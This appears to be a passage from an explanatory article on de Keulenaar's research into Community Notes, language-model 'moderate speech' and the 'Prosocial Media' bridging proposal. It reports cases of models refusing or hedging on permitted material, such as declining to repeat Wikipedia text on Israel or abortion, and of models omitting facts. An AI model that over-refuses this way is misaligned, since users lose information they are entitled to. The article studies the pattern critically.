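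De Keulenaar downloaded all the notes and picked out those in Dutch. Removing the ones about matters outside the Netherlands left 6,430 notes on 4,718 posts. She used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to sort the posts by topic and the authors by type, and checked the results by hand. Wars and historical conflicts were the largest named category, with 941 posts, including 358 on the war in Gaza. Dutch politics accounted for 623 posts, immigration for 367 and conspiracy theories for 136.

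Most notes still needed more ratings, so X did not show them, especially those on wars, migration and Dutch politics. The notes that raters found helpful were mostly on posts about conspiracy theories. Volunteers who disagree about immigration policy can apparently still agree that a claim about a secret world government is false. Rogers says other studies have also found too little agreement on controversial subjects for notes to appear.

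A note may have been labelled "Needs more ratings" because raters split along political lines, because too few raters spoke Dutch, or because the note was poor. A general shortage of raters is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the difference between topics. A researcher would need to compare notes with similar numbers of ratings to separate these causes.

In de Keulenaar's figures, "alternative influencers", a category that includes conspiracy theorists, received the most notes. Right-wing and far-right politicians and parties accounted for 9.02 per cent of the posts with notes, against 3.86 per cent for the centre-left. These percentages are weighted, so they are not simple shares of posts. Because unresolved notes dominated the data, she gave each post less weight the more common its rating status was. Under her formula, a status sixteen times as common as another counts only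 twice as much in total. The figures also do not show bias against the right, since its politicians may post more often or make more false claims.

### The case for building consensus

Despite these results, de Keulenaar thinks the idea behind Community Notes is worth developing. She argues that people will never agree for long on which posts are harmful, and that removal deals with such posts only after someone has written them. A platform that rewarded agreement across groups might give users less reason to write them. Users could also debate the rules, so that decisions would have some public backing before a platform enforced them.

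She applies this to the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The law draws on norms against discrimination that took hold after the war, and many users no longer accept how platforms interpret them. She warns that resistance could undermine the whole law if platforms keep removing posts without public deliberation. Among other measures, she proposes legally requiring every platform to include at least one bridging algorithm in its recommendations, an idea close to the "Prosocial Media" proposal she co-wrote the same year.

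Her immigration data only partly support this argument. About 61 per cent of the posts opposed immigration, and de Keulenaar argues that hateful language may be hard to distinguish from the rest of such a negative debate, and that removing it would shut out a significant part of public opinion. Yet only 6 per cent of posts scored above 0.80 for hate. By her totals, at least 6,600 of the 14,049 posts against immigration scored below 0.25, so the classifier did not treat opposition to immigration as hate in itself. X could have deleted the worst posts and left most of the debate alone. Her stronger point is that people would still have disagreed about which posts were hateful enough to delete.

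She herself raises serious doubts about bridging. X makes money from attention, and a few notes may do little against a system that rewards inflammatory posts. Political scientists describe consensus-building as a long and sometimes endless process, while the algorithm reduces it to a pattern in ratings from people who never have to talk to each other.

Rogers adds that notes involve a trade-off. Outsiders can check them because X publishes the notes and their ratings, which they can hardly do with demotion. But notes are slow, and the post stays fully visible while volunteers decide. This became a bigger problem in 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and began testing a system based on X's algorithm on Facebook and Instagram. An accurate note about Gaza can stay hidden for as long as one camp rejects it, and American users of those platforms no longer have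 fact-checkers' labels as an alternative.

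## What does de Keulenaar say about language models and the design of social media?

De Keulenaar's research on platforms deals with companies that moderate what their users write, but chatbot developers also have to moderate what the chatbot produces. They train language models to avoid offensive language, give balanced answers and acknowledge complexity on disputed subjects, and de Keulenaar calls the result "moderate speech". Many researchers who study the limits of models "jailbreak" them, or trick them into giving answers their developers tried to prevent. In the study she worked on during her Microsoft Research internship, de Keulenaar looked instead at the refusals, hedges and other careful wording that models produce in ordinary use.

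### Risky questions and controversial ones

De Keulenaar took her questions from Reddit, where some forums, called subreddits, exist specifically for uncomfortable questions about sex, violence, politics or history. Developers do not always include such questions when they test their models. In the extended abstract for a conference in autumn 2024, she reports 250 questions from 165 subreddits, in six languages, and in the 2025 version, 526 questions. Both versions cover eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, three versions of Claude, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

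She compared the answers by two kinds of score, risk and controversy, and a question can score high on both. The risk score, which measures potential harm, came from Llama's and OpenAI's moderation tools. She also used OpenAI's tool on the Dutch posts about immigration. The controversy score came from Reddit. She does not explain how it was calculated, but Reddit generally ranks a post as controversial when it gets many upvotes and a similar number of downvotes.

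Two invented questions illustrate the difference. "How do I get into my neighbour's wifi without the password?" is a risky question, but hardly anyone would defend breaking into the network. "Should museums return objects taken in colonial times?" puts nobody in danger, but people disagree about it for serious reasons.

The models mostly answered risky questions with a refusal or with counter-speech, which opposes the question's premise or purpose. They answered controversial questions with what de Keulenaar calls "defusive" answers, which shifted in tone between agnostic, diplomatic, academic and "emphatic" (possibly a slip for "empathic") and mostly avoided a clear position. When the models did take a position, it was not necessarily the same each time.

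She attributes this to a tension between anticipation and deliberation in value alignment, the effort to make models act on human values. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harm. Developers can do this with scores because people largely agree on what is harmful, so a company can collect examples and train a classifier on them. Deliberation means negotiating a disagreement. If half the people labelling an answer call it fair and half call it biased, the average score matches nobody's opinion. Votes on Reddit can measure how divided people are about a question, as her own study assumes, but a developer cannot work out from them how a model should answer it.

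This is a sensible account of the problem, but the contrast in the answers could have other causes. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. De Keulenaar checked how consistently each model answered a sample of the questions, but the extended abstract gives no figures. The subject of a question also affects the tone. A model might reasonably sound academic about colonial history and sympathetic about a divorce, which a reader comparing the two answers could mistake for inconsistency. Her categories may also exaggerate the contrast, since they divide answers to controversial questions more finely than answers to risky ones.

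Another problem with the risk scores is that OpenAI and Meta made both the tools that scored the questions and four of the eight models. If a company trains its model to refuse whatever its classifier flags, high scores and refusals will coincide almost automatically. Separate results for Claude and Mistral, which come from other companies, would show whether the pattern is more general.

### How refusals have changed

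The models in the study are now several generations old, and later research shows that refusals have changed. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models refused 77 per cent of the time and gave an ethical reason in 70 per cent of those refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4 per cent. Across all 16 models, 39 per cent of refusals included some safer help. De Keulenaar's category of counter-speech still fits many of these answers, though newer models sound firmer and less apologetic.

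Li and colleagues also collected a second set of answers from 13 of the models. On the 138 requests in both sets, the frequency of each refusal feature changed by about three percentage points on average, so random variation probably does not explain the general style of refusals to harmful requests. The study did not cover questions that were merely controversial, where de Keulenaar found the inconsistency.

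Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. But GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion that September. OpenAI had announced neither change. Repeating an encyclopaedia article is easier than answering a loaded question, so these rates probably understate how often models refuse in conversation. Because refusals can change in this way, a study like de Keulenaar's, which samples each model at one time, may reflect only the company's policy that month.

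Companies and models can also treat a controversy as a risk. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested how models handle criticism of governments. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that models may be spreading some governments' restrictions on speech to users elsewhere. The Board found that when models advised against protesting under restrictive governments, they often cited safety and legal risks and seldom praised the government. Protest can be dangerous in such countries, so the advice has some basis. But it treats a political question as only a question of safety, which makes de Keulenaar's two categories hard to separate in practice.

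Her focus on tone could also miss what a model leaves out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* distinguishes "hard" censorship, such as refusals and error messages, from "soft" censorship, in which a model omits or plays down important facts. It examines answers about political figures from 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models. An answer can sound diplomatic and still omit the reason a politician is controversial. None of these later studies repeats de Keulenaar's comparison, so it is uncertain whether current models change tone on controversial questions as much as the older ones did.

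### "Prosocial Media"

"Prosocial Media" proposes a platform that would show users disagreements, whereas moderate speech tends to defuse them. De Keulenaar published it in February 2025 with the economist Glen Weyl, Luke Thorburn of King's College London, the free-speech scholar Jacob Mchangama, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

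The plan responds to three problems. Users cannot tell whether a popular post has wide support or is popular only among people like them, so they may overestimate how many others share their views. Platforms rank posts by engagement, which rewards divisive material. Platforms also depend on advertising aimed at individuals, so they earn nothing directly from helping groups understand each other.

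The remedies are labels, a different ranking and a different source of income. All depend on communities, which the platform would identify from declared memberships, such as a church or an employer, or from patterns in what users like. Most people would belong to several. For each community, the platform would look for "bridging" posts, which the community's main subgroups all accept. Where subgroups disagree, it would use "balancing", giving each a fair share of attention. The six authors take the pairing of bridging and balancing from the Hutchins Commission, an American inquiry of the 1940s into the duties of the press, which wanted newspapers to provide both a common account of events and a representative range of opinion.

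Suppose a woman in a cyclists' group sees a post arguing that her town should close its centre to cars. Nearly all the cyclists approve of it, but the town is divided. She would see a label showing that cyclists agree on this and that the town is debating it. If she clicked on "debating", she would see the main arguments on each side, perhaps summarised by a language model, and each side's leading posts. A local shopkeeper who was not a cyclist would see only that the town is debating it.

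To rank the post, the platform would first calculate a score for each community:

*score = interest × the larger of bridging strength and divisive strength*

Divisive strength measures how closely a post is associated with one side of a dispute. With invented numbers, the post might have an interest of 0.9 and a bridging strength of 0.9 among cyclists, for a score of 0.81. In the town it might have an interest of 0.8 and a divisive strength of 0.7, for a score of 0.56. The platform would multiply each score by the woman's attachment to that community and by the weight the community has in the algorithm. If her attachment to both is 0.5 and both weights are 1, the post gets 0.405 + 0.28 = 0.685. Its share of her feed is that number divided by the total for all posts. (The full formula also includes a term for conflicts among a user's own loyalties.)

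Communities could pay for more weight, and part of the money would go to the people who wrote the posts. If the town doubled its weight, posts that united the town would rise, and so would posts from both sides of its disputes. But if the cyclists doubled theirs, the car-free post would rise to 1.09 in the woman's feed, and nothing in the formula would raise the shopkeepers' reply by the same amount. Weyl told TIME that a payment to boost one group's content would also bring up content from other perspectives, but under the formula this happens only when the paying community contains both sides. The paper matches each divisive post with counterparts of similar strength, but the feed calculation doesn't use these matches, so a platform would need an additional rule.

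The same gap matters for misinformation. A false claim can unite a community, as the "great replacement" does in parts of the far right, and would then count as bridging there. In written remarks quoted in *Can Social Media Bring Us Together?* (Iyer, 2025), Thorburn answers that people belong to many communities. The claim would have to compete with posts that unite the others, and its label would show where people dispute it. That would help a user whose communities disagree about the claim, but much less someone whose communities all believe it. Weyl accepts that white supremacists might come to understand their shared beliefs better through such a system, but considers this "reasonable and even desirable" because the rest of society would also learn what they believe. The YouTube debate that raised Richard Spencer's standing gives some reason to doubt this.

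Iyer points out that an organised community with money could buy attention that an informal one could not afford. The paper gives #MeToo as an example of a movement that began with no natural representative to manage its account. It proposes that platforms help such groups organise, partly because the groups might become paying customers. A platform would then have much more reason to help a movement with wealthy supporters than an association of poor tenants, unless it redistributed some of the income or a public body paid.

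Iyer also doubts that users would make the effort. They would have to join communities, adjust how much each one influences their feed and read the other side's arguments, and the paper acknowledges that few people use the controls platforms already offer. The platform could infer most settings from behaviour, but then users would have less say over which communities it assigned them to. Nobody has tested the whole design, and Thorburn told Iyer that the best way to settle the open questions is to work on them with real platforms. Some platforms had expressed interest, and TIME reported that the authors were talking to Bluesky, a competitor of X. The paper suggests starting small on a service like X or Threads, with labels and new rankings for a few communities.

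### Experiments on parts of the design

Researchers have tested rankings much like the one in the proposal. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues, including Thorburn, recruited 9,386 Americans around the 2024 presidential election for a six-month experiment. Participants installed a browser extension that either left their desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X unchanged or altered them with one of five algorithms.

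Across the five algorithms, an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues calculate that this would reverse about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. The effect is small and is one of only three significant results among ten planned outcomes. A separate experiment gives it some support. When researchers moved hostile political posts down users' feeds on X, attitudes to the opposing party improved by two points (Stanford University, 2025).

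The results are less encouraging for the specific kind of ranking that de Keulenaar and her co-authors want. The closest match, "Diverse Approval", replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Its effect on hostility was not statistically significant on its own. Moving up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning also had no statistically significant effect by itself, but hostility fell by 0.042 standard deviations when the algorithm also moved insults and outrage down. Adding posts from credible news organisations reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations. The experiment was too small to show with confidence which algorithm worked best, though all five were estimated to reduce hostility.

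On average across the algorithms, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes per day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A platform that can change its ranking without losing much attention may not need the proposed payments from communities. However, "Diverse Approval" reduced time on X, and users of the five algorithms reported slightly worse experiences on average.

The experiment did not test the labels or the payments, and its only opposing communities were the two parties. The proposal in "Prosocial Media" is also meant to create common knowledge, so that people know others in their community are seeing and accepting the same post. The experiment could not test this because the extension changed each participant's feed privately.

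A simulation can change the feeds of everyone on a network at once, though only for artificial users. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used a language model to simulate 500 users with profiles based on an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow each other. In the basic version, the study's index of partisan division was −0.84, meaning that about 92 per cent of the links between users with party loyalties were within a party. When the feed favoured posts with empathetic or reasoned language, the index moved to −0.74, or about 87 per cent. Partisan users also lost some of their advantage in attention, but attention became slightly more concentrated on a few high-scoring posts.

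Another version showed users more posts from the opposing party, which is the closest any of these studies came to balancing. It had little effect, because the simulated users still mostly engaged with people on their own side. This suggests that fair exposure alone would achieve little, but the labels and summaries of arguments that "Prosocial Media" proposes might make opposing posts more useful to readers.

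Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the trouble may come more from how networks grow through reposting and following than from the algorithm. Their basic version used a simple algorithm that filled half of each feed with popular posts by strangers. Partisan clustering remained when they showed posts in chronological order instead, which supports at least part of their conclusion. If they are right, a new ranking would have to be combined with changes in how people form connections.

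In both studies, the algorithms that looked for bridging language assessed posts by their wording, not by whether opposing groups had approved them. This is a poor substitute for the bridging in "Prosocial Media", because an algorithm that promotes posts for their tone could promote the scholarly-sounding racism that de Keulenaar studied on YouTube. An algorithm based on approval from different groups probably would not.

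Simulated users also need to be checked against real ones. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared ways of getting people to engage with verified news by simulating 13,835 users. The results for one of these, adding news to the feed, broadly agreed with an experiment on humans. This is encouraging for simulating simple changes to a feed, but partisan conflict is a harder test because developers have trained the underlying models to produce moderate speech. Simulated partisans may therefore be more polite and easier to persuade than real ones.

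### Views on AI beyond speech

De Keulenaar's published views on AI mostly concern speech and public debate. She comes closest to a wider statement in a short passage of "Prosocial Media", written with five co-authors. They warn that automating intellectual work could disrupt how societies reach agreement and make collective decisions. They do not want platforms to treat AI systems as citizens, but they would use these systems to find agreement between communities, under standards that the communities set.

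Her own study gives a reason to be careful with that plan, because the platform would rely on a language model to summarise controversies, and she found models least consistent on those subjects. A model might describe one side's case in an academic tone and the other's with sympathy, or soften both until neither side recognised its position. According to the paper, model output needs rigorous cross-checking because models make things up. The platform could ask members of each community whether a summary represents their view fairly before showing it to anyone else.
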